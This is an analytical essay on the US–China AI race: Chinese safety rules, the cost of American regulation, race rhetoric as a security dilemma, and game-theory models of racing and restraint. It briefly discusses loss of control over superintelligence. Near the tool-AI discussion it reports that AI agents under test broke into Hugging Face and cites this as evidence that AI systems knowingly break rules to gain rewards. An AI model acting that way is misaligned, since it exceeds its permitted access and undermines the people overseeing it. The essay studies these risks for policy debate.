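Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* observes that the CAC preferred to work through technical standards. The framework comes from TC260. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found that its second version showed growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and about people losing control of AI, but proposed weak countermeasures. TC260 released a third version in September 2026. That month, Concordia AI reported that the regulator had flagged loss of control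 and the use of AI in biology as risks.

China also set up new AI safety bodies. In 2024 Sheehan suggested watching for a Chinese counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, and the Carnegie Endowment reports that one opened in February 2025. A new working group on AI safety standards first met on 31 March 2026. Its chair, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Lab, told members to anticipate "frontier risks in advance", according to AI Safety in China. Two years earlier, at a Shanghai conference, he and Yao had argued that research urgently needed to shift towards safety.

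Two further sets of rules followed in April 2026. In one, the industry ministry and nine other bodies ordered universities, research institutes and companies to set up ethics committees to review AI projects, as Concordia AI reports in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. This extended the rules to research, which the 2023 measures had not covered. But because each institution sets up its own committee, it largely supervises itself.

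On 10 April the CAC and four other agencies issued rules for AI companions, chatbots designed for lasting emotional relationships. The University of Cologne describes these as the first national rules of their kind. Regulators again softened the final text for industry, but they banned AI partners for minors.

None of this amounts to a policy on AGI. CAICT, a leading state-affiliated think tank, ranked loss of control over AGI as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term (AI Safety in China summarises its report). CAICT also invites companies to register for its safety assessments (ChinAI, *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*), so the testing appears to be voluntary.

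China Media Project argues in *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) that the Party's political goals remain central to what the state calls AI safety, and that parts of this concept are "fundamentally unsafe" by the standards of freer societies. An American and a Chinese official could therefore agree that AI must be safe while the American is thinking of pathogens and the Chinese official of dissidents. That is a good reason to read each rule closely, though testing whether a model helps people make biological weapons is useful whichever government requires it.

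Chinese companies may be adopting safety measures before the law requires them. In September and October 2026, Concordia AI reported that Zhipu had released a model in stages, ByteDance had created a safety department, and Moonshot had limited Kimi's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Moonshot's decision suggests that speed is not its only concern.

### What would American safety rules cost?

Even if Chinese rules are strict, American rules could still do more damage to American companies, so the size of the burden matters. Astral Codex Ten's estimate of 1% to 2% of training costs starts from the budgets of METR (about $5 million a year) and Apollo Research (about $15 million), two non-profits that test AI models for dangerous abilities. Astral Codex Ten allows $25 million for a large company to do similar work and guesses that GPT-6 would cost at least $25 billion to train, so testing would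 add at most 0.1%. People at AI labs told the blogger that paperwork, staff and delay would raise the true cost about tenfold, to 1%.

If a rule added 2% to the cost of training, the upper figure, an American company that could have trained a model ten times as large as China's best could still train one about 9.8 times as large. Even if ten rules each added 10% to the original cost, training would cost twice as much and the company would keep a fivefold advantage.

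Chip policy affects the US lead over China much more than safety rules do. Astral Codex Ten cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 without chip smuggling, and ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. Direct sales of advanced chips could reduce that advantage to twofold. Safety rules would have to make training five times as expensive to do as much harm. A politician who opposes safety rules because of China but supports selling it advanced chips is supporting the policy that would shrink the US lead more.

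The blogger is more worried about laws that cost more to follow, such as Colorado's 2024 act, which requires schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI in their decisions to assess it for discrimination every year. Thousands of small users would have to pay for these assessments, and some might give up on AI altogether. If Ding is right that adoption decides who benefits, such a law could harm America's position more than any test of a frontier model.

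Some safety rules might even help the United States compete. California's SB 53 makes large developers report how they protect unreleased models from theft, and better protection would make it harder for Chinese spies to copy them. Abiri goes further, arguing that well-designed rules often speed up innovation because companies and investors like certainty. Part of his case rests on an analogy with environmental standards for cars, which is thin support for a claim about AI, but the claim that light rules cost little doesn't depend on it.

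These calculations account for money better than for delays. If American companies needed a licence before each release and getting one took three months, the delay would equal the low estimate of their current lead over China. But it would hold up sales more than research, because a company could keep training its next model while it waited.

The best evidence on licensing comes from China. Its companies have needed approval for public chatbots since August 2023, yet DeepSeek caught up with OpenAI's reasoning models in about four months. Lenient enforcement and the exemption for research probably explain much of that, so an American licence that also covered research could slow development far more. But China did not fall further behind after it introduced checks before release, which weakens the claim that a country with such checks must lose the race.

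## Could talk of a race start one?

Several critics feared that American talk of a race would lead Beijing to start racing to AGI, even if it was not doing so in 2024. The worry is older than ChatGPT. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) in November 2017, four months after China's State Council published its AI plan. They treated the race narrative and an actual race as separate dangers, and argued that either could tempt developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely.

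They thought the race was partly real, since research groups were competing for a small pool of talented people and governments had announced large ambitions. But they wanted to find other ways of describing AI that might encourage countries to work together. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) took up their point, arguing that a race makes precautions less likely "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality". Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, denied that there was an AI arms race, but thought that competitors who believed in one might skimp on testing and deploy unsafe systems.

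These arguments are about what people do once they believe in a race. In 2024 critics added that the talk could also change what the rival does. Pieced together from their essays, the sequence is:

1. American executives and officials say that AI will decide which country dominates.
2. Chinese leaders hear them and believe it.
3. US export controls convince those leaders that Washington means to keep China down.
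4. Beijing puts more money and effort into AI.
5. Americans point to that effort as proof of a race, and the talk gets louder.

This sequence can happen even if nobody involved wants a fight. International relations scholars call the pattern a security dilemma. One country takes steps to protect itself, a rival sees them as a threat and responds in kind, and both end up less safe. Abiri describes the same pattern when he writes that race talk creates "self-fulfilling cycles".

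Whether talk can set off such a cycle depends on what Beijing wants. Suppose, for illustration, that Beijing assigns a value of 4 to both countries holding back, 3 to racing alone, 1 to both racing, and 0 to holding back while America races. If Beijing puts the probability that America is racing at p, the expected value of holding back is 4(1 − p) and that of racing is 3(1 − p) + p, so racing is the better choice once p passes one half. American speeches that raised Beijing's estimate from 40% to 60% would then start a race that Beijing would rather have avoided.

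But if racing alone were worth 5, Beijing would race whatever it thought the Americans were doing. The race narrative also includes the claim that the first country to build AGI will dominate for good, which implies that racing alone is worth a great deal. Persuading Beijing of this could be enough to start a race.

### China as an audience

Werner gave the fullest version of the argument in Palladium Magazine in August 2024. AI companies were addressing Washington's regulators and security agencies, she wrote, but China "is an audience too". Altman had just warned that if China took the lead, it would force foreign companies to share their users' data and might build new cyberweapons. Werner asked how such warnings would sound in Beijing. If Chinese leaders accepted that a country left behind in AI would be permanently subject to the interests and values of others, they could logically try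 either to catch up or to stop AI development altogether.

Catching up would take a lot of money and probably espionage. China might steal the trained weights of American models, and Werner doubted that a private company could fully protect them, even with government help. Stopping AI development would mean disrupting advanced chip production, most of which takes place in Taiwan. If China took the threat of Western domination seriously, she warned, "it might well attempt to pre-emptively take Taiwan at any moment".

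She argues that the great powers have avoided war with one another since 1945 partly because none expected a rival to gain strategic dominance. A government that does expect this has a reason to strike first. The Cairo Review also mentions Taiwan when it warns that zero-sum thinking about AI raises the risk of conflict.

Werner thought the cycle had already begun, with each side's measures giving the other a reason to do more. The United States had imposed tariffs and then chip controls. China had responded by restricting exports of gallium and germanium, two materials used in chipmaking, and in May 2024 it had announced a $47.5 billion fund for its chip industry.

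Werner's warning about Taiwan is a deduction, and he offers no evidence that anyone in Beijing reasons this way. China has claimed Taiwan for decades for reasons unrelated to AI, and an invasion could wreck factories that Chinese companies would like to use. But the deduction is awkward for Aschenbrenner, because a rival that believes his claim that superintelligence could destroy its nuclear forces has a strong reason to act before the superintelligence is ready.

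Werner thought it would be disastrous for America to give up its technological edge, and she did not want China to reach parity. She called AI "a technology too powerful to allow rivals to have the advantage in", and said that this was her own belief. She accepted that raising the alarm would be reasonable if Beijing were fully committed to AI and Washington were lagging. She proposed better protection for model weights and an international arrangement that would give other countries access to the best models on secure hardware and help them build their own skills and computing power.

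This is a problem for her argument. If AI really is too powerful to leave to a rival, Chinese leaders can work that out without Altman. Her proposal addresses the problem better than her complaint about rhetoric does, because a share in the benefits would make coming second less frightening. But access that Washington could switch off would not reassure Beijing much. The Chinese government discourages its companies from buying Nvidia's chips, so it is unlikely to want to depend on American models.

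### The nation or humanity?

A month before Werner's article, Gideon Futerman published "Against Aschenbrenner", a reply to "Situational Awareness". He used securitisation theory, which studies how people come to see an issue as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside normal politics. The theory starts from the observation that people do not respond to dangers in proportion to the harm they cause. Futerman imagined a coal plant near a border whose smoke kills ten people a year in the neighbouring country. Nobody would expect that country to bomb the plant, but if a missile from across the border killed five people, bombing the launch site would seem a real possibility.

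On this theory, an issue becomes a matter of security when someone with enough authority declares that it threatens the survival of something, and the relevant audience agrees. If AI threatens the nation, the natural response is to seek military strength and keep secrets, but if it threatens all of humanity, mutual restraint makes more sense.

Futerman accused Aschenbrenner of choosing the nation. By his count, "Situational Awareness" contains the phrase "national security" 31 times and the word "humanity" six times. Of its seven uses of "existential", three refer to a race with China and only one clearly refers to the danger that AGI poses to humanity. (Werner applied the same theory to Altman, whose "we" in The Washington Post seemed to her to mean both himself and the United States.)

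The counts give a fair idea of the essay's emphasis, though they miss passages that describe the danger in other words. They don't measure whether the essay changed anyone's mind. Futerman acknowledged that The Economist had written about the essay without naming its author.

Futerman relied on a 2023 doctoral thesis by Nathan Sears of the University of Toronto to show that the choice between nation and humanity has consequences. Sears studied ten issues that people had presented as threats to all of humanity, from the control of atomic energy in the 1940s to the loss of biodiversity. Futerman lists four as at least partial successes: the ozone hole, nuclear winter, nuclear non-proliferation and biological weapons. Sears found that where the great powers failed to act, concern for national survival had outweighed concern for humanity.

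This pattern is weak evidence that national-security language causes failure. There are only ten cases, and some overlap, since four concern nuclear weapons and two concern climate change. One of the ten is AI itself, whose outcome is still unknown. The pattern also follows partly from the definitions. Sears counts a case as a failure if states do too little to keep humankind safe, and states that have put national advantage first already come close to meeting that definition.

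The successes were also easier. Industry could replace the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and giving them up cost no army an advantage. Because nuclear weapons were militarily useful, governments had a reason both to talk about national security and to keep the weapons. Futerman's own example is a dispute that gentler speeches would not have settled. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control. According to Futerman, it failed partly because the Americans already had the bomb and the Soviets would not stop building one until the Americans had given theirs up.

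Futerman's narrower point, that a government can keep racing after its rival has dropped out, has better historical support. The Manhattan Project began out of fear of a German bomb and continued after the German effort had failed. Officials who had spent years treating AI as a matter of national survival might not want to give up any of a comfortable lead for safety, even though Aschenbrenner hoped they would.

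### Did Beijing listen?

The American side of the sequence is easy to document, and the language has become stronger since 2024. The day after Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang ran a full-page advertisement telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". According to Lawfare, Vice President JD Vance worried that pausing for safety might leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that AI will soon be powerful enough to "alter the balance of power among nations", and that America and its allies must stay ahead. Anthropic published it on 14 May, the day Trump began talks with Xi Jinping in Beijing.

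The best direct evidence that American rhetoric affects Chinese policy debates is a remark by one unnamed person. Samm Sacks of New America, a think tank, was at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House released its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. According to her account, reported by Transformer, a Chinese participant said the plan had made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. The remark is about safety advocates losing ground, and it doesn't show that the government started an AGI programme.

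Chinese commentators have sounded less frightened than one would expect from Werner's argument. According to Asia Times (2026), state media and other commentators said that summer that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared Beijing was getting ahead. They pointed to AI partnerships China had just formed with 28 countries. They expected more American controls, which they thought would only push Chinese companies to become self-sufficient. Scholars at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai wrote that competition was intensifying but that the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "remain promising". A government that thinks it is winning has less reason to panic, though state media write for the public and may not reveal what leaders say in private.

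The effects of export controls are easier to trace than those of speeches. According to Phenomenal World, Biden's chip rules were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. Beijing has also been reluctant to let companies buy Nvidia's H200, as one would expect if it no longer trusted American suppliers. The rules grew partly out of the race narrative, so American talk probably did change Chinese behaviour, if only indirectly.

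It is harder to say how much of the Chinese effort came from the controls. Beijing launched its first chip fund in 2014, eight years before the broad American controls, and its third in 2024. The controls presumably made the work more urgent.

Chinese spending on AI gives little sign of a crash programme. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, an average of about nine times as much per company. A shortage of chips may explain part of the difference. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an estimate that Huawei would produce 1–2% as much advanced AI computing capacity in 2026 as the United States.

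Americans have often cited Chinese efforts as a reason to do more. Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, though Wang's lobbying was only one possible cause.

DeepSeek comes closest to being a case where talk of a race helped start one. Export controls probably encouraged it to use less computing power, and David Sacks then cited its R1 model as evidence that the race was close. But DeepSeek's money came from a hedge fund, and there is no public evidence that anyone in the Chinese leadership responded to American talk by ordering a push for AGI.

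The first and last steps in this sequence, Americans talking of a race and Americans citing China's progress, are therefore well documented. There is good evidence that the controls strengthened China's drive to make its own chips. It is still conjecture that American talk has persuaded Chinese leaders to race for AGI.

### Would China compete anyway?

Talk of a race may be mostly a symptom of rivalry. Beijing published its AI plan in 2017, when hardly anyone in Washington was talking about AGI, and it would no doubt have kept competing even if Altman and Aschenbrenner had written nothing about it. After Trump's visit in May 2026, the Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) concluded that strategic competition between the two countries "remains unchanged". Graylin, who criticises the race narrative, also accepts that the competition is real. CSET, Toner's centre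 at Georgetown, calls the way people talk about AI a "barometer" of opinion, which implies that the talk reflects opinion rather than causing it.

This is a good answer to anyone who blames the whole rivalry on rhetoric, but a weaker one to Werner and Futerman. They feared that talk of a race would change what China was competing for, and a country can compete hard in chips, cars and robots without trying to build AGI first.

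Supporters of export controls would add that hardware matters far more than essays. Feith calls computing power China's "principal chokepoint". Werner partly agrees, writing that China's chances of catching up depend on factors "far more significant than the securitization of technology". The progress of AI itself may be the strongest signal, since a Chinese leader who wonders whether AI could decide a war can watch what the latest models do.

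Saying less might not help much either. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He guessed that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin, urging him to build one too. If American companies went quiet about the power of AI while spending hundreds of billions of dollars on it, Chinese analysts would probably still conclude that it was powerful.

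Safety researchers as well as hawks describe AI as immensely powerful. In a 2023 editorial criticizing people who warn that AI could wipe out humanity, Nature argued that talk of AI as an all-powerful machine fuels competition between countries. Grace and other safety researchers give such warnings to slow AI development, but a general who hears them might remember only that AI is powerful.

Another reply is that American restraint would not bind Beijing. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026) argues that Americans would more or less obey any agreed rules while the Party made sure that its own people did not, so China would gain by slowing everyone else down. It compares this with Germany's conduct under the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's under nuclear arms control. The comparison has some force, because the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons,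 which Futerman counts as a partial success, and then ran a huge secret programme to make them.

That is a good reason to demand verification before agreeing to limits, but not to keep announcing a race, because speaking more calmly does not require trusting anyone. Calmer language may weaken domestic support for large public investments, since Werner thought alarm about China was nearly the only way left to get both parties to back them.

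### The talks of 2026

US and Chinese officials met in Geneva in 2024 to discuss AI, and Biden and Xi agreed later that year that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. This suggests that race talk did not reinforce itself as strongly as some critics feared, since that should have made it hard for the two governments to discuss AI at all. In May 2026 Transformer warned that race narratives were damaging the prospects for cooperation, but also noted a report that Washington and Beijing were considering official talks.

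Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing that month to a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). On 20 September, officials discussed a channel for raising concerns about AI, as eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026) reports. When Xi visited Washington later that week, the two leaders announced the dialogue and a channel for handling AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued its working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

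The two governments used different names for what they had agreed to. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House on a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council on an "AI Dialogue". Trump dislikes the term "AI" and uses "super intelligence" for the technology in general, so the American name is not evidence that either government was planning for AI far beyond human abilities.

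Rhetoric can be a poor predictor of policy. In the spring of 2026 Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary who led the American side, wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". In November he told an audience in New York that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Chinese officials presumably know that American politicians talk differently to voters and to negotiators, so they may discount the speeches.

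Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination on AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump told the wider summit that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

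The next day Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention this, so the agreement may be less firm than he made it sound.

Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements also did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Meanwhile, Washington had imposed new curbs on AI chips. Analysts told CNA that these could strain the improved relationship (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026).

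Talk of a race did not prevent diplomacy, then, but the wish to stay ahead limited what diplomacy could achieve. When Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. A hotline does not slow down either country's developers as limits on what they may build would, and the two leaders did not announce any such limits.

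## Why would racing make advanced AI more dangerous?

In September 2026, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. Safety researchers had modeled this trade-off mathematically 13 years earlier. Their argument starts from the idea that precautions take time and that people who are afraid of coming second will take fewer of them, so it does not depend on how good Chinese models are.

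### A model of cutting corners

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagined n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

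A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that reduces its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e to the team, so it gains εse/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now slightly more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. Teams keep cutting corners until the gain no longer exceeds the cost, which gives:

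s = μ/(ne), with a maximum of 1

With two teams and μ = 1, full enmity (e = 1) leads both to choose a safety level of s = 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, both choose total safety and the chance of disaster is zero. Every team in the model wants to avoid a disaster, and each chooses sensibly given what the others are doing.

Race talk makes this worse by raising enmity (e), which in the model is how much a team would lose from a rival's success divided by how much it would lose from a disaster. A speaker can raise e by making the rival sound worse or AI sound safer, and Andreessen's 2023 essay did both. Warnings like Grace's lower e, which partly answers the complaint that talk of all-powerful AI only encourages competition.

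Lower enmity does not always remove the danger, however. Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. For two teams with μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | e = 1 | e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

In 2013 they thought real developers were closest to the top row, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers now publish their benchmark scores and analysts measure the gap between countries in days, so the bottom row may describe developers better today. But nobody knows how far any developer is from superintelligence.

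The number of teams also affects the risk. With five teams that know nothing about capabilities, the chance of disaster at e = 0.5 is 60% instead of zero. The teams in the model could be companies or countries, so better relations with China would not stop Anthropic, OpenAI and Google from competing with each other.

Much also depends on μ, which measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is 2 or more, two teams that know nothing about capabilities choose total safety even at full enmity. Total safety in the model means no chance of disaster, and nobody yet knows how to achieve that. If it takes years of research, the temptation to skip it is strong. Astral Codex Ten's estimate that safety rules would add 1% or 2% to training costs doesn't show that μ is high or that developers have little to gain by skimping, because those rules would pay for tests and reports, not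 total safety.

The model leaves out war and any agreement between teams to slow down or share safety research. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged that real teams might dislike some rivals more than others and adjust their choices over time. The percentages show which changes make a race more or less dangerous, but because of these omissions they are not forecasts.

There is some evidence that competing developers behave this way. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note in *Against racing to AGI* that in 2024 OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control superintelligence. OpenAI had promised 20% of its computing power to that work and reportedly broke the promise. But its closest competitors were American, so this is better evidence about competition in general than about competition with China. And some developers make sacrifices for safety even while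 they are behind, as Moonshot did when it limited Kimi's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

### The entente and the suicide race

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei proposed an entente strategy in which a coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up AI quickly and limit its adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority, which he called the stick. The carrot was a share in the benefits of AI for countries that supported the coalition, an offer he compared to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the coalition's worst adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off accepting the same bargain than competing. He hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently in the position they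 enjoyed when the Soviet Union collapsed.

The physicist Max Tegmark, who leads an AI safety research group at MIT, replied the same month in *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024). He focused on the phrase "scaling quickly", which he took to mean racing to build AGI. Like Grace, he denied that the contest over AGI was an ordinary arms race. He called it a "suicide race" and argued that both sides would lose massively if either one built AGI, because developers are closer to building it than to knowing how to control it.

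He thought so partly because most work on alignment, the attempt to give AI the goals that people intend, had only trained chatbots not to say harmful things, and researchers still could not properly measure, or even define, a language model's goals. He also expected the first AGI to combine a language model with memory, databases and other software, and he thought research on controlling such hybrids was extremely primitive. He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan. He argued that commercial secrecy was no excuse for companies to withhold one, because a company that loses the race is still better off if the winner can control its AGI.

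That last argument also gives competitors a reason to help one another with safety. Rendall and colleagues cite a Cold War precedent, in which the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A country could likewise share its alignment research without waiting for a treaty.

Tegmark's word "suicide" fits only if losing control of AI is close to certain. Amodei and Aschenbrenner accept that it could happen, but think they can prevent it. Tegmark also wrote that the entente strategy "virtually guarantees" that China will race, but no one has yet shown that Beijing's response is that certain.

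His alternative was to develop "tool AI" at full speed, meaning controllable AI that helps people with specific goals, such as developing medicines or reducing road deaths. Each country would set binding safety standards for AI, as it already does for drugs and aircraft. He noted that jet engines must have a failure rate below 0.0001% an hour, and he wanted AGI developers to provide a similar numerical guarantee before they could release it. The rules would cover development as well as release for systems that people might not be able to control. He expected the United States and China to adopt such rules out of self-interest, then harmonise them and press other countries to follow. He thought beneficial AGI would be worth the wait even if it took another couple of decades.

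Since then, it has become harder to distinguish tools from uncontrolled systems. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of the break-in as evidence that AI systems already knowingly violate rules to get the rewards they were trained to seek. Agents that do this are not tools by Tegmark's definition. A strict regulator might therefore have to restrict a kind of AI that companies already sell, which makes his proposal more relevant than in 2024 but also more expensive.

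### When does holding back pay?

Tegmark expected countries to restrain themselves out of self-interest. Whether they would depends on how likely they think a race is to end in loss of control.

Take a country with the payoffs imagined earlier for a Beijing that would always race: 4 for mutual restraint, 5 for racing alone, 1 for a race between both countries, and 0 for holding back while its rival races. Now suppose that anyone who races might lose control of the AI, which would be worth −10 to both countries. If both race and cut corners, suppose that the risk is one and a half times as high as when only one does. The country's expected payoffs are then:

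| Risk if one country races | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back while rival races | Both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 | Always race |
| 10% | 4 | 3.5 | −1 | −0.65 | Do what the rival does |
| 20% | 4 | 2 | −2 | −2.3 | Always hold back |

With no risk, this is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint. Above a risk of about 7%, it becomes a trust dilemma, where each country wants to hold back as long as the other does. Above about 15%, racing is a mistake even if the other country is already racing.

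The payoffs are invented, so the exact thresholds don't mean much. But experts disagree enough about the risk that two governments could agree on the value of winning and still make opposite choices because they believed different experts. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that median forecasts of human extinction from AI are often around 5%, while between 38% and 51% of AI researchers in a large survey saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

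Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also arrive at a trust dilemma, but by different reasoning. They start with a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual restraint is worth 3, racing alone 4, a race between both countries 2, and being left behind 0. They lower the value of a two-sided race to 1 because it could end in catastrophe in many ways, and the value of racing alone to 3 because the winner might not gain a decisive advantage. They raise the value of mutual restraint to 5 because cooperation would bring its own benefits.

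Oddly, their conclusion depends less on the catastrophes than on doubts about the prize and hopes for cooperation. After the first change, racing still scores higher whatever the rival does (4 against 3, or 1 against 0). They could have given the danger more weight, because a country that races alone can also lose control, and because they set aside the possibility that extinction would be much worse than a rival's victory. They also take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless. They consider such certainty unrealistic, but many race advocates believe China is certain to race.

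Roussel and colleagues fix the risk from racing at 15% and ask how bad a catastrophe would have to be before countries chose to pause. They set the value of winning safely at 1 and the harm from a catastrophe at C. For two evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all contest, where a slight lead makes victory likely, their formulas imply that each would pause if the other did once C passed about 1.6, but that neither would pause alone until C passed about 8.9. If the outcome is less predictable, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners improves a country's chances less. Confident predictions about who will reach superintelligence, and how, could therefore make a pause harder to arrange.

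The 15% figure is a judgment loosely based on surveys, and a different figure would change the thresholds. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite opinion polls, the Bletchley Declaration, Biden's executive order on AI, and a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which gained more than 30,000 signatures. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter. Most of this evidence is Western, apart from the declaration, which China signed. Trump later revoked Biden's order, so greater public concern does not reliably change what a government does.

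### The Manhattan Trap

A month after the Commission called for an AGI programme, Katzke and Futerman (2024) tried to show in *The Manhattan Trap* that the case for one is self-defeating. They granted two of the race advocates' assumptions: that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. If both are true, they argued, racing could start a war, end in loss of control over the AI, or destroy democracy in the country that wins.

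Like Werner, Katzke and Futerman thought that a threatened rival might strike first. It might attack American data centres or chip factories, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. They saw only three ways to avoid this:

- The rival might not realise what was at stake, but then it would not be racing either.
- The project might stay secret, which is unlikely because it would need enormous data centres and a great deal of electricity.
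- The rival might think it could win, but then the race would be too close for anyone to slow down for safety.

Better security can keep Chinese spies from stealing the American model and erasing America's lead, but it also gives Beijing more reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that real governments would attack, because it is hard to imagine China or the United States starting a war with a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. They think an attack would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even against superintelligence. If Fearon is right, a country that falls behind has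 less reason to attack, but the winner also gains much less.

The two assumptions also imply a greater danger of losing control of the AI. An AI that could defeat the armies of great powers could presumably defeat the army of the country that built it. The AI would also have to improve extremely fast to give that country a decisive lead before others caught up, which would leave little time to check whether the methods for controlling it still worked. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is in absolute terms.

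This is a good argument against Aschenbrenner and the Commission, because they cannot answer it by saying that AI will be less powerful without weakening their own case for racing. It does not apply to Andreessen, whose case did not rely on superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can pursue a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence.

They recommended an agreement not to build superintelligence, with inspections to verify compliance. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country, racing alone 2, a two-sided race 1, and holding back alone 0. With those payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival is doing the same, so even rather poor inspections would be enough. In the 10% row of the table above, the threshold rises to 41%. Inspections can therefore be imperfect, but how reliable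 they must be depends on payoffs that nobody can measure.

Another difficulty is that inspections thorough enough to prove a country is complying may also reveal its military secrets. Katzke and Futerman cited research suggesting that arms control works best when a weapon is easy to tell apart from civilian technology and is not built into the wider economy. They thought a superintelligence project would meet both conditions. That looks doubtful in 2026, when the companies that build the most advanced models also sell them to the public. An inspector would have to work out whether a huge data centre was serving customers, training the next chatbot or building a superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman admitted that more efficient algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make inspection harder. Rendall and colleagues expect that people will eventually be able to build superintelligence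 with widely available hardware.

In 2025 Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had both warned against falling behind China, joined the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks in proposing an alternative to racing called "mutual assured AI malfunction". Each country would deter its rivals from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage their projects, with missiles as a last resort. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might work for a while but could not work for ever, because researchers can improve algorithms without a large data centre for anyone to attack. They also worry that if cybersecurity improves, missiles might be the only threat left, and a mistaken belief about what a rival was training could start a nuclear war.

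### What would the winner do next?

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, Gwern asked advocates of racing what America would do with its lead if everything went to plan. In this scenario, America reaches AGI a year or two before China. Xi Jinping then realises his mistake and orders a crash programme, which can copy or steal from a working example.

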